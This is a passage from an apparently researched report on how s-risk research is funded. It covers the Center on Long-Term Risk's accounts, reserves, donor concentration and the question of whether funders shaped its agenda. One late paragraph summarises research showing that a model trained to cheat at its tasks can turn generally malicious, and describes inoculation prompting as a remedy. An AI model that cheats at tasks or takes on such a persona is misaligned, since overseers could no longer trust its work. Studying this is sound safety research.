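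However, EAF seems to have counted as a related party too. In the same note, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) described taking over furniture, equipment and improvements worth £48,611 from EAF, and then stated that it had no other related-party transactions. Because EAF collected money for CLR from many sources, a donation from someone unconnected to CLR could have reached it as a grant from a related party.

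Tallinn's 2021 award of $1,218,000, for example, went through EAF's American affiliate. If the affiliate passed the money to the UK charity and CLR classed it as a related-party payment, Tallinn supplied about a third of the £2.73 million, though he had no known seat on a board connected to CLR. In that case, CLR would have had up to 2.8 effective funders even if Polaris gave all the rest.

The same problem affects 2023. EAF collected the gifts from the 2022 appeal, about £1.25 million. If EAF passed them on in 2023, they could account for three quarters of that year's £1,631,234 from related parties. Most of that total would then have come from two anonymous donors, and little of it from Polaris. EAF may instead have spent some of the money on CLR's behalf, in which case that part never entered the UK charity's accounts.

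Polaris may no longer have counted as a related party after Donnelly left CLR's board in July 2023. Suppose, for illustration, that Polaris gave £1 million in each accounting period, spread evenly, and stopped being a related party halfway through 2023. The reported amounts would fall from £1 million to £500,000 and then to nothing, even though Polaris's giving hadn't changed.

His departure may not have ended the connection. Jonas Vollmer, who sat on the endowment's board in 2021, remained a CLR trustee throughout 2024. If he was also still on the endowment's board, CLR may have kept treating Polaris as a related party. CLR does not explain in its accounts how it classified any funder.

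The 2024 figures give some support to the idea that Polaris had been reclassified. That year the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) received about £1.6 million in grants from organizations it did not class as related parties. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave CLR nothing in 2024, and Open Philanthropy is not known to have given it anything. CLR stated that Polaris, by then renamed Macroscopic Ventures, was funding it. Some of the £1.6 million may have come from the second appeal and from EAF, which was starting to wind down, but a large part could well have come from Polaris.

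So the fall from 81% to 20% is poor evidence that CLR became less dependent on Polaris. The accounts are compatible with either a large decline in Polaris's support or almost no decline.

CLR's 2023 income can be broken down slightly further, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund awarded it $1,327,000 directly. If CLR recorded all of it that year, the grant was worth about £1.07 million, or 35% of income. Related parties supplied another 54%, which would leave only about £340,000 from everyone else. The grant was the kind of large institutional funding CLR had hoped for, but it came from an existing donor.

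### Why direct donations looked so small

CLR's direct donations, which were £8,904 in 2023, are a poor measure of its support from individuals. The 2022 appeal alone had raised more than a hundred times as much, but EAF collected those gifts, so any that it passed on would have reached CLR as grants from another charity.

Gift Aid, a British tax scheme, lets a charity claim an extra 25p for every pound a UK taxpayer gives, so the amount claimed helps to show who made the recorded donations. In the first period CLR received £18,774 in direct donations and £4,693 in Gift Aid, or 25%. In 2023 it received £8,904 in donations and £2,207 in Gift Aid, again almost 25%. The recorded donations therefore came almost entirely from British taxpayers. CLR's supporters in Switzerland, Germany and the United States mostly gave by other routes.

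In 2024 direct donations rose to £172,252, and CLR reported no separate Gift Aid income. The increase may have come from a few donors outside Britain who had begun giving to CLR directly as EAF wound down. One donor from the 2023 appeal could have supplied most of it with a gift of $200,000, worth nearly £160,000. Without the number of donors, we can't treat the increase as evidence that CLR had broader support.

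### From six months to more than twelve

When CLR's trustees approved the first accounts in October 2023, CLR had about ten months of reserves. Its cash more than doubled during 2023, to £2.07 million. That year's surplus of £1.04 million was roughly the size of Tallinn's grant, so without the grant CLR would have roughly broken even.

The trustees kept the two minimums but now aimed to build up reserves of 12 months' spending over time, which they put at £2.82 million. At the end of 2023, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had about £1.9 million in the bank after subtracting its debts and the money reserved for the CLR Fund, enough for eight months at the 2024 budget. When the trustees signed the accounts in October 2024, they reported enough for more than 12 months, but they were counting money owed to CLR and money other charities were holding for it, which those organizations still had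 to pay.

In 2024 CLR's income fell by 24% and it ran a small deficit. Its cash still rose by about £450,000, mainly because £281,849 of the year's spending was depreciation and write-downs of assets it had already paid for. CLR had also not yet paid £115,000 that it expected to owe for restoring its old premises.

Nearly all of the write-downs were for the office that had used so much cash in 2022. CLR gave up the lease at the end of 2024 and completely wrote off the improvements, about two years after paying for them. The office and its contents, including the write-downs, rent, maintenance and the expected restoration bill, accounted for 42% of CLR's recorded spending in 2024, while staff accounted for 36%. CLR then moved to premises where its remaining lease commitment was £57,600, down from £417,047 a year earlier, which left it freer to cut costs if a large funder withdrew again.

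## The end of the Effective Altruism Foundation and the growth of Macroscopic Ventures, 2025 and 2026

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) decided to shut down in 2024 and began to liquidate. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) reports in its 2024 accounts that EAF passed on the donations intended for CLR. EAF stopped operating in 2025 and encourages its supporters to turn to CLR in its closing notice.

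By then EAF's role in s-risk work was mainly to channel money. Together with sister charities in the United States and Germany, it accepted donations for CLR, and it paid out some of the CLR Fund's grants. It had already given up its general donation service. According to EAF's *Switzerland For Swiss taxpayers only*, Effektiv Spenden took over tax-deductible giving to a wide range of charities for Swiss donors in late 2021.

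The closure probably affected individual donors most. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had been paying CLR directly since 2023, but donors in Switzerland, Germany or the United States usually can't deduct gifts made directly to a British charity. Suppose a donor can deduct her gifts from income taxed at 40%. A gift of €350,000, the size of the largest in CLR's 2023 appeal, then costs her €210,000 in take-home pay. Without the deduction, she could give only €210,000 at the same cost.

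A determined donor can look for another intermediary. CLR lists Community Foundation Ireland among its institutional funders, but community foundations often pass on money from private donors, so that entry may represent a single person's donations.

CLR's accounts should become easier to read now that gifts no longer arrive as grants from EAF. They may also show lower income for a while, because EAF's last transfers can't be repeated. If EAF still counted as a related party in 2024, those transfers came to no more than £471,584, about a fifth of CLR's income that year.

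### A much richer endowment

While EAF was closing, CLR's specialist funder, Polaris Ventures, was growing quickly. It renamed itself Macroscopic Ventures in early 2025. It made about $10 million in grants in 2024, according to the grants directory Granted AI, and around $30 million in 2025, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*.

Macroscopic Ventures' own profile on the jobs site Idealist, *Macroscopic Ventures*, puts its grants and investments at up to $100 million a year combined. The organization has a team of 14 and expects to deploy "significantly more capital in the years ahead". Granted AI describes the $100 million as a planned total for grants alone, but the funder's own profile is better evidence. Grants may be well below $100 million a year, because that total includes investments in companies, which can earn the money back.

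Polaris reportedly had about $150 million when FTX collapsed. Spending $100 million a year would use that up in 18 months, so Macroscopic has probably become much richer since then or expects to.

Its shares in the AI company Anthropic are the most likely reason. The endowment, then called the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), invested in Anthropic's Series A and Series B, its first two large funding rounds. Jaan Tallinn led the first, which raised $124 million, according to EA Forum. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, led the second, which raised $580 million. It is unknown how much CERR invested in either round or how many of the shares it has kept. But Anthropic has since become one of the leading AI companies, and even a small early stake could now be worth more than everything Polaris owned in 2022.

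Dustin Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's Series A. He, Macroscopic and Tallinn have all funded CLR's work at some point. Moskovitz is probably the least exposed of the three, because his fortune came from Facebook. But if Anthropic's value fell sharply, Macroscopic and Tallinn might both have to cut their giving.

### What Macroscopic pays for

EA Forum describes three aims for Macroscopic:

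- preventing conflict between AI systems, for example through cooperative AI
- keeping malevolent or fanatical people from misusing AI, for example through better information security or control over the computing power that AI needs
- improving the welfare of AI systems

In its own profile, Macroscopic adds animal welfare.

Most of this closely matches the scenarios that worry s-risk researchers. AI conflict is CLR's main subject, a malevolent person with advanced technology could cause deliberate cruelty on a huge scale, and AI welfare concerns the digital minds in DiGiovanni's example. But neither description mentions s-risks. The EA Forum describes the first aim as reducing existential risks, and a donor could support the whole programme without giving special weight to extreme suffering.

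CLR is the only known Macroscopic grantee that names reducing s-risks as its purpose. The EA Forum lists CLR as a grantee alongside the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), a New York University programme on minds and ethics, and the Institute for Law and AI. Granted AI's list of past recipients omits CLR and adds Eleos AI, Rethink Priorities and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, among others.

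Neither list gives an amount for CLR, but CLR's spending gives a rough upper limit. It spent £2.36 million in 2024, or about $3 million. If it spent about the same in 2025 and Macroscopic paid for all of it, that would have been a tenth of Macroscopic's grants. The true share was almost certainly smaller, because CLR had other donors, including SFF, which awarded it $200,000 that year, a grant also listed on Longterm Wiki. The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) adds nothing to the total because it takes money only from individuals. In 2021 CLR received about 6% of CERR's known commitments, so s-risk organizations may always have been a minor part of what this endowment funds.

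AI welfare has attracted other funders. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy announced the Digital Sentience Consortium with Macroscopic and The Navigation Fund. It funded research fellowships, career changes, and applied projects. Its organizer argued that society may be about to create large numbers of systems whose nature is unclear, and was most excited about projects that look good from several worldviews. Funders who disagree about how much suffering matters can still pay for these together.

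Longview estimated that only a few dozen people worked full-time on digital sentience. 80,000 Hours gives a similar figure for s-risks, fewer than 50. A small field can evidently attract several institutions at once, so the size of their field alone doesn't explain CLR and CRS's narrow funding base.

### CLR's budget for 2026

On 4 December 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) appealed for $400,000, less than the $2,170,000 it sought in 2022 or the $770,000 in 2023. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the money would pay for one to three researchers running experiments on AI models, one conceptual researcher, a community coordinator and computing.

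CLR's average cost per staff member in 2024 was about £50,000, or $67,000 at the December 2025 exchange rate. At that rate, three new employees would cost about $200,000 a year and five about $335,000, leaving some money for computing. New researchers may cost more, because the average could include summer fellows.

CLR was asking for money to expand. In October 2025 its trustees reported more than 12 months of reserves, including money that others owed it or held for it. Jesse Clifton had stepped down as executive director in January, and one of his two successors, Mia Taylor, left in August. CLR also cut back its community building and took four summer fellows, down from ten the year before, though it said it had kept the group small on purpose.

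CLR had recently received grants from two institutions outside its usual list of funders, CAIF and the Foresight Institute (a nonprofit that funds work on new technologies), for a project on what makes an AI model spiteful. CLR's researchers tested, for instance, whether a model trained on games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss becomes spiteful in other settings. CLR did not publish the size of either grant.

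The grants broaden CLR's funding less than they seem to. CAIF began with $15 million from the endowment, so its grant may come indirectly from Macroscopic. The Foresight Institute is more independent. It gives about $5 million a year, partly for work on groups of AI systems, but it has begun to ask for specific projects instead of taking general applications. A grant for a specific project can pay for an experiment on spite, but probably not for CLR's less conventional research.

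The Center on Long-Term Risk updated its list of institutional funders in October 2026. The list mixes past and present support. It includes Open Philanthropy, whose only known grant for s-risk work dates from 2019, but omits CAIF and Foresight.

The result of the $400,000 appeal and CLR's total income for 2025 are unknown. SFF's $362,000 award in 2026 would have covered 90% of the target, unless CLR had already counted on a grant from SFF when it set the target. No newer public appeal from CLR is known.

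### Cooperative AI finds other funders

CAIF has had more success finding partners. On 11 June 2026 it announced a fund of up to $10 million for research on the risks of large numbers of interacting AI agents. Its partners were Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds research. Google's charitable arm also provided support (Cooperative AI Foundation, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, 2026).

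Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 or, in a second tier, up to $1 million. A $1 million grant would be two and a half times CLR's appeal for 2026 and five times CRS's.

CAIF invited research on:

- realistic environments for testing groups of agents
- how such groups behave and fail
- the systems agents use to establish identity, build reputations and make commitments
- ways to monitor agents and limit the harm they do together

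CLR could plausibly apply under several of these headings. Commitments are central to its work on bargaining, since two AI systems that each commit to a harsh threat may both carry out their threats.

The announcement contains nothing about s-risks or suffering. CAIF argued that companies are starting to deploy agents that deal with other companies' agents, and that markets will solve only some of the resulting problems. A public agency can defend spending on the rest. When CERR funded the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) in 2021, the lab's director had said that few independent AI systems interacted yet. Five years later, the topic has a practical use, and a funder can support it without holding any view about the far future.

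No comparable group of funders has paid for s-risk work under that name. The contrast is partly unfair, because CLR and CRS have rarely sought money from such institutions publicly, and CLR is wary of drawing attention to s-risks. They may also have applied privately and been turned down.

The $10 million may not all be new money for the field, either. CAIF did not say how much each partner was contributing, and some may come from CAIF's own funds, and so ultimately from Macroscopic. Eric Schmidt, who also invested in Anthropic's Series A, set up Schmidt Sciences with his wife Wendy, while ARIA's money comes from the British government.

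### CRS lives on a few individuals and cheap labour

CRS has historically spent about $125,000 a year. Four people joined its team in 2025, and it expected to need at least $200,000 in 2026 (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2025). It had $75,000 in reserve, enough for four and a half months at the new rate, and estimated that it needed at least $150,000 more to cover 12 months of spending.

The Center for Reducing Suffering wrote in its appeal for $200,000 that the first $100,000 would let it keep key staff. It had therefore hired people before it had the money to keep them all for a year.

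A reader asked how seven people could work on such a small budget, which at some organizations would be one person's salary. A co-founder replied that many of them were part-time, the equivalent of about five full-time posts. He added that pay was moderate and that he didn't need a regular salary. The $200,000 budget comes to about $40,000 per full-time post, including all other costs.

CRS's unpaid co-founder is in effect one of its donors, although his work isn't counted as income. If he left, CRS might have to pay someone to do the same work.

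The Center for Reducing Suffering's *2024 Financial Report* (2024) covers January to October of that year. CRS started with £68,971, received £102,550 in donations and spent £89,939, 99% of it on salaries and paid trial tasks for job applicants. It carried forward £57,646, about £24,000 less than the other figures imply, and the report gives no reason for the difference.

The number of people who gave the £102,550 is also unclear. The Center for Reducing Suffering describes its supporters as a diverse group of individuals, but the total is small enough that one person of fairly ordinary wealth could have given a large share of it. A single gift of £50,000 would have made up almost half of the total and put H at 0.24 or more, as concentrated as if there were about four equal funders or fewer.

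At the end of 2025, CRS was looking into applying for outside funding. It can offer tax deductions on large gifts only through an intermediary, and only in some cases, so it has much the same difficulty with foreign donors as CLR has had since EAF closed.

### The CLR Fund's 46 grants

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) supports people outside the organization through its CLR Fund. *CLR Fund* lists 46 grants, many of them tiny, worth about $1.6 million in total at the exchange rates of the time. Macroscopic gave away about 18 times as much in 2025 alone. In the table, follow-up payments that CLR lists as part of an earlier grant count towards the year of the first payment.

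| Year of first payment | Grants | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2 | $53,000 |
| 2019 | 6 | $223,000 |
| 2020 | 5 | $354,000 |
| 2021 | 7 | $531,000 |
| 2022 | 8 | $193,000 |
| 2023 | 5 | $98,000 |
| 2024 | 10 | $171,000 |
| 2025 | 1 | $1,000 |
| 2026, to March | 2 | $7,000 |

Half of the grants were smaller than $16,000. The largest, $251,060, went to the University of Michigan in 2021 for Michael Wellman's research on AI agents that bargain, and CLR disclosed that the fund's managers had disagreed about its merit. Only three other organizations received grants, and none of the four works mainly on s-risks, so the fund has never supported a second s-risk research group.

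It has mostly funded individuals. Twelve grants for university study account for about two fifths of the money. Anthony DiGiovanni received $83,343 as a doctoral student and later became a researcher at CLR. Niels Warncke received £3,200 in May 2024 for a project with CLR's staff, then joined as a summer fellow. By the end of 2025 he was leading CLR's experimental research.

Since 2023, the fund's three managers have been Tobias Baumann, Stefan Torges and Emery Cooper, who choose grants by simple majority. Baumann and Torges have both sat on CLR's board since July 2023, so two CLR trustees can approve a grant without Cooper's vote. Baumann also co-founded CRS, and Cooper works at FOCAL, according to CLR. An outside researcher who applies to the fund after CLR has turned them down will therefore be assessed partly by CLR trustees.

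The fund does not make grants to CLR or its affiliated projects because of the conflict of interest. It has supported several former CLR employees, and said in two of these cases that two of its three managers at the time had worked with the applicant. It defended grants within its network as particularly cost-effective because the managers already know the people, but said they were also spending time getting to know others.

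Money has not always been the fund's main constraint. In 2019 it gave $39,200 to the Wild Animal Initiative for research it considered outside its main priorities, partly because it had so much money available. The fund ended 2024 with £127,507, yet it lists only three grants since then, worth about $8,000 in total. It may have had few good applications, or its managers and CLR's reduced staff may have had little time to look for them. The balance was restricted, so CLR could not use it for the researchers it wanted to hire in 2026.

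## Whether a few funders determined the cause's size and agenda

Few people have paid for s-risk research, and a lack of money held back the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in 2022 and 2023. In other years, CLR seems to have had more trouble finding and keeping people than raising money. There is less reason to think that funders chose CLR's subjects than that they limited its size, because its researchers had settled on most of those subjects before the large funders arrived.

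### When money was the limit

In the clearest example, CLR's community-building staff left and CLR could not immediately replace them because of "funding uncertainties," as Clifton reported in late 2023. Progress on building a community around s-risks was slow that year.

A delay like this can have lasting effects, because community work finds future researchers and donors. In 2022 CLR's staff had individual contact with over 150 people who might contribute, and thought that five to ten of them could turn out to be very valuable. If a six-month vacancy halved that number for a year, the field would lose two to five such people, which is a lot when it has fewer than 50 workers.

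But the vacancy arose because people left, and a lack of money then delayed the replacement. The Center on Long-Term Risk also kept its main programmes going. It reports that 24 people took part in its introductory fellowship in 2023 and ten in its summer fellowship.

The 30% budget cut in December 2022 is further evidence that money mattered. CLR had planned to expand its outreach, events and resources for people interested in s-risks, but warned that it would have to scale back these plans without more capacity.

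Clifton's remark that $100,000 a year from one donor could be very impactful is weaker evidence. At CLR's average cost per staff member in 2024, that sum would pay for about one and a half posts. Clifton also called talent an important constraint, and said there was still a strong case for people well suited to direct work to do that instead of earning money to donate. CLR clearly had a use for more money, but it did not say that money was its main problem.

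CLR still grew after the shortfall. Its average staff count, with part-timers counted proportionally, rose from 9 in its first accounting period to about 13 in 2023 and 17 in 2024. The last increase probably overstates the growth of the permanent team, since spending on staff fell by 9% that year. Summer fellows and people on temporary contracts may account for much of the 2024 increase.

### When people were the limit

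In 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), which then housed CLR's work, left $600,000 in its grants fund unspent, partly because it lacked a grants analyst. EAF offered jobs to a grants analyst and an operations analyst that year, but one candidate declined and the other appointment did not work out within the first few months. The research team also lacked a leader with academic experience and management skills.

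Similarly, community building at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) shrank in 2024 and 2025, even though its trustees reported more than 12 months of reserves in both years. CLR attributed the decline to changes in leadership and strategy and to the end of temporary contracts, and did not mention a lack of money.

A charity with large reserves may still be unable to afford to grow. CLR aims to hold 12 months of spending, so every new post raises its reserve target. Hiring three employees at the 2024 average cost would take about $200,000 for their first year, plus another $200,000 to keep reserves at 12 months. That would use the entire $400,000 that CLR sought for 2026.

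A narrow funding base can slow a charity's growth even when the charity appears well funded. CLR aimed to hold 12 months of reserves, with a minimum of six. At the end of 2023, the difference between the two was £1.41 million, enough to employ 28 people for a year at the average cost per person. CLR named loss of funding as a key risk and managed it partly through these reserves. With more funders, or more reliable ones, it could probably have held smaller reserves and hired sooner.

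### Few sympathizers and little publicity

There may be few donors because few people find the cause convincing. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* lists several obstacles that have little to do with money. People associate the subject with particular ethical views and think it conflicts with other moral aims. The cause also fits badly with the goals that naturally motivate people, and even those who accept it are often unsure what to do about it.

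These obstacles put off researchers as well as donors. Suppose half the members of a movement accept each of the three beliefs behind s-risk work, and the beliefs are independent. Then only one in eight accepts all three. A rich new funder could raise salaries and fund more fellowships, but it would still recruit mostly from that eighth.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) also chose to limit its publicity. It described its community's growth in 2022 as modest and said its care in communicating about s-risks limited its outreach. It expected growth to stay at this low rate unless it found a way to reach a mass audience within effective altruism.

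Funders may have contributed to this caution. Open Philanthropy wanted careful communication when it made its 2019 grant. But CLR also had its own reasons for caution, and it stayed cautious after the grant ran out. The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), which publishes freely, has remained even smaller than CLR.

### Why unpublished research puts off new donors

A donor who reads a charity's work can change her mind about it. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that a research group is excellent, and will give only if the chance is at least 30%. She expects an excellent group to produce an impressive paper in a given year with probability 60%, and a mediocre group to do so with probability 20%. If she sees an impressive paper, the chance that the group is excellent rises to

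(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 43%

and she gives. If the group keeps all its papers private for safety reasons, she learns nothing, stays at 20% and gives elsewhere. An excellent group loses her money in this way just as a mediocre one does. A donor who has seen the private drafts can still be persuaded, so the group ends up depending on people who already know it.

A significant majority of CLR's 2022 research had not reached its target audiences, although CLR expected to share or publish much of it later. It did publish a series of posts on when technical work can reduce AI conflict, but they drew little engagement. In 2023, most of its work on how AI systems might rush into dangerous commitments also stayed private. Clifton wrote that CLR had accumulated "a lot of research debt" and that its priority for early 2024 was to turn internal progress into something it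 could share.

Years earlier, a reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Foundation's plans for 2019 had asked for evidence that its research was useful, and remarked that funders find it very hard to tell which organizations reliably produce good work. The foundation answered that a talk on s-risks had been well received on the discussion site LessWrong, that another institute had quoted several of its publications in a research agenda, and that researchers elsewhere had usually been positive in person. Outsiders could check the first two claims, but these were better evidence of interest in the work than of its correctness.

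Even a sympathetic expert could be lukewarm about CLR's work. Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in a testimonial for the 2022 appeal that CLR had occasionally seemed to make "small amounts of legible-to-me progress". He was glad somebody was doing the job but thought CLR put effort into obvious dead ends.

Secrecy and concentrated funding can reinforce each other, because donors with inside knowledge do not need a charity to publish. CLR has published many of its recent experiments on AI models, and other laboratories have built on them, which may weaken this cycle. But donors impressed by these experiments still cannot judge the conceptual work on s-risks, much of which remains private.

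### Concentrated funding at other nonprofits

Research on nonprofits gives little reason to think that concentrated funding normally keeps an organization small. In *How Nonprofits Get Really Big* (2007), William Foster and Gail Fine studied the 144 American nonprofits founded since 1970 that had reached $50 million in annual revenue. Most raised the bulk of their money from a single type of funder, such as government or corporations, and organized themselves to suit that type.

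Foster and Fine chose organizations that had succeeded, so their finding does not show how many others relied on one type of funder and failed. They also measured concentration by type of funder, so a charity with a million small donors would count as concentrated.

Mark Hager and ChiaKo Hung reached a slightly different result in *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Nonprofit Financial Health* (2019), a meta-analysis of 296 effect sizes from 40 studies. They found that nonprofits with more varied income tended to be in better financial health, but the association was small. They also studied mainly variety among types of income, so their result does not show how much a second foundation would help a charity like CLR.

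In the history of s-risk funding, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) started with a single funder, the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), an endowment now called Macroscopic Ventures. CERR's commitment gave CAIF the time and staff to attract other funders, and five years later it had several large partners.

### Concentration in AI safety as a whole

Other AI safety groups also depend on a few large funders, and some have grown quickly. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces the funding commitments that FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, obtained in 2025. The group's main supporters include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

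If these four had given equal amounts and nobody else had contributed, H would be 0.25, or four effective funders. But the last of them is the Georgetown University centre that Open Philanthropy helped to launch, so some of its money may come from the same source as Coefficient Giving's. Counting the two as one funder raises H to 0.375 and lowers the effective number to about 2.7, compared with about two for CLR in 2021. FAR.AI's base may therefore have been only slightly broader than CLR's, although its commitments were about ten times CLR's annual spending.

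BlueDot Impact is a more extreme case. A single funder, Open Philanthropy, gave it a 2025 grant that averages $8.5 million a year, nearly three times what CLR spends.

The funders closest to s-risk work also had plenty of money. SFF awarded about $35 million in 2025 and Macroscopic about $30 million. If each had given a tenth of that to CLR and CRS, the two s-risk organizations would have received $6.5 million, roughly twice their combined spending.

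The funders' decisions affected how large the cause could become, but so did how little its organizations asked for. The two organizations' public appeals for 2026 totaled only $600,000. Both may have asked for less than they could use because they expected to raise little. CLR has had trouble keeping staff, so it is doubtful that it could have spent several times its budget well, at least in the short run.

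### Which came first, the idea or the money

*The External Control of Organizations* (Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik, 1978) sets out the standard argument for expecting funders to steer an organization. Its resource dependence theory holds that an organization tends to comply with whoever controls the resources it needs. The pressure to comply is greatest when the resource is important, the provider is free to withhold it, and few others could provide it. CLR's largest grants met all three conditions.

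If its funders used this power to choose its subjects, the subjects should have changed after the money arrived. The table compares the dates.

| Date | Event | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2017 | Caspar Oesterheld proposes surrogate goals and Tobias Baumann publishes the idea | The idea |
| Late 2018 | EAF plans research on AI conflict, bargaining and surrogate goals | The idea |
| July 2019 | Open Philanthropy makes its $1 million grant | The idea, for the main subjects |
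| January 2020 | CLR's agenda on cooperation and conflict appears | The idea, though EAF published the agenda after the grant |
| May and September 2021 | CERR commits $18 million to cooperative AI | The idea |
| 2025 | CLR studies malicious and spiteful AI personas | The idea for spite, unclear for the rest |

A surrogate goal is an extra, harmless goal given to an AI system to attract threats. Baumann compares it to a honeypot in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. For example, an extortionist might threaten to cause a blackout by attacking a power grid run by an AI. The AI's designers could make it care as much about preventing somebody from burning a certain pile of banknotes as about preventing a blackout. The extortionist can then threaten to burn the banknotes, which is easier than attacking the grid. If negotiations fail, the banknotes burn and the grid keeps running.

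The scheme works only if the AI treats both threats alike. If it gives in less readily over the banknotes, the extortionist will go back to threatening a blackout, and if it gives in more readily, it will invite more threats.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld worked out the idea of surrogate goals at the center's predecessor in 2016 but did not publish it. Baumann wrote a post about it in 2017. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at another institute, independently proposed something similar. Private donors were paying for nearly all the work at the time, so no large institution can have ordered it.

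At the end of 2018, about seven months before Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant, EAF planned to study bargaining, decision theory and measures such as surrogate goals. It also planned to publish a research agenda and hold a workshop with AI experts. It later published the agenda, and in May 2019 it held the workshop near San Francisco with 21 researchers from institutes and laboratories including DeepMind and OpenAI.

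*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) covers the subjects planned in 2018 and adds some closer to mainstream computer science, such as how today's AI systems learn to cooperate. The grant may have helped pay for this, but the change could also be explained by Clifton's background as a doctoral student in statistics or by the contact with AI laboratories that EAF had gained through the workshops.

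Open Philanthropy's influence is easier to see in how the agenda presents the work. The introduction describes the aim as preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation, which someone with no special concern for suffering can support. In one of the agenda's examples, two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each. The first would win a war with probability 60%, and war would do 20 worth of damage to each side. If they fight, the first can expect 60 − 20 = 40 and the second 40 − 20 = 20. If they instead let a trusted simulation with the same odds decide who gets the territory, they can expect 60 and 40, so both gain, whatever they value about the land.

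Open Philanthropy wanted its grantees to emphasize this kind of shared objective. The wording is also a natural way to describe research on bargaining, and EAF had its own reasons to seek allies. The grant may have encouraged the wording, but we can't tell from the agenda alone.

The published agenda lists Clifton under both CLR and the Polaris Research Institute, whose name suggests a link to the endowment but does not show that the endowment paid for the agenda. CLR adopted its present name only in March 2020, so someone must have edited the listing after the agenda first appeared.

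**Cooperative AI.** CERR's gifts enlarged a field that already existed in outline. They came more than a year after the agenda, and ideas from outside CLR also preceded them. The paper *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* inspired CAIF's work. According to CAIF, the first workshop on cooperative AI took place at a major machine-learning conference in 2020.

The growing field of cooperative AI offered CLR collaborators and an audience, which may have affected what CLR did. In 2022 CLR was developing what it called the first cooperative AI dataset for evaluating language models. In 2023 its researchers and outside collaborators published Welfare Diplomacy, a version of the board game Diplomacy designed for studying cooperation between AI systems. CLR, however, said it started experiments because it had come to think that anyone hoping to influence advanced AI should practise on existing systems.

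By 2025 CLR's experiments were about how training gives a model a malicious character. Its researchers helped show that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as cheating at its tasks, can make it malicious in general. They also led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which researchers ask for the bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it unprompted later.

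EAF listed hatred, sadism and other malevolence among its important topics in 2019, and CLR's researchers published a post on making AI systems less spiteful in 2023, before CAIF and the Foresight Institute supported CLR's experiments on spite. The origin of CLR's wider work on personas is less certain. Its trustees wrote that the experimental team would probably choose in 2025 between personas and using AI to automate conceptual research, but nothing shows whether the prospect of funding affected the choice.

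### Funders can also choose among existing ideas

A funder can shape a field without originating any of its projects, so these dates do not settle the question. Suppose ten researchers each have a project and a funder pays for two. Both projects existed before the funding, but the funder has still decided what the field will study.

CLR kept working on acausal cooperation, the idea that distant agents who reason alike might cooperate without any contact, even though the subject has little appeal to institutions. This is some evidence that funders did not determine its agenda. In 2022 a group of three at CLR worked on this and other broad questions, until one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, left for OpenAI. CLR was still writing about avoiding mistakes in acausal trade in 2025. It could do this partly because most of its large grants were for general support.

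EAF had also said that its publications and grants would depend largely on "the ideas and motivation of the researchers", and called its list of topics a menu. The range of CLR's later work makes this believable, although an organization might say the same thing whatever its funders wanted.

EAF wrote in December 2019 that it had decided to do less public moral advocacy and more research on s-risks, in response to feedback it had sought from other longtermists over the previous four years. It added that it considered research more pressing anyway. Much of this feedback came before the grant, so the grant cannot have caused the whole change. But EAF already knew that large donors disliked extremism, and under resource dependence theory an organization may adapt to a funder it only hopes to attract. This is the best argument that money changed the agenda, though it concerns advocacy more than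 the choice of research questions.

### Reasons for donors with other priorities

When CLR ran short of money in 2022, it appealed to donors who wanted to reduce s-risks. It also appealed to those who cared about conflict between AI systems in general, acausal cooperation, or questions relevant to all longtermists, such as when advanced AI would arrive.

For the last group, CLR pointed out that former summer fellows had gone on to other longtermist organizations, including Redwood Research and Longview Philanthropy, though it admitted that it had not systematically assessed its effect on their careers. A donor focused on s-risks could be discouraged that some of the people CLR trained went to work on other things. Kokotajlo, who had recently left, wrote in a testimonial that AI cooperation and reducing s-risks were "high priority almost regardless of your values".

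In the appeal, CLR adapted its case to a wider group of donors, but the research it described already existed, so the appeal is not evidence that CLR changed its work to please them. A donor interested only in AI conflict could give to CAIF, and one interested in AI safety generally had many larger groups to choose from. CLR was the obvious choice mainly for people who cared about s-risks, so the additional reasons may have brought in few new donors.

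### Influence in the other direction

In resource dependence theory, the funder is an outsider who wants something from the organization. That describes Open Philanthropy fairly well but CERR badly. CLR advised CERR on its grants, including those for cooperative AI, so CLR's researchers helped direct the funding.

Some researchers have since moved into grantmaking. Clifton, who wrote the 2020 agenda and later ran CLR, is now a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic and a trustee of CAIF. David Althaus was vice president of CERR in 2021. The year before, he and Baumann had written an essay on reducing risks from malevolent people. The EA Forum lists the essay as further reading on Macroscopic, which now funds work to keep such people from misusing AI.

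CAIF also warns in its grant policy that an AI able to commit itself to a fair agreement could commit itself to a coercive threat, a worry long familiar to s-risk researchers. It therefore prefers to fund research that advances the beneficial uses of such abilities faster than the harmful ones. Three CLR staff helped set up CAIF and may have brought this concern with them, though researchers in other fields could have reached it independently.

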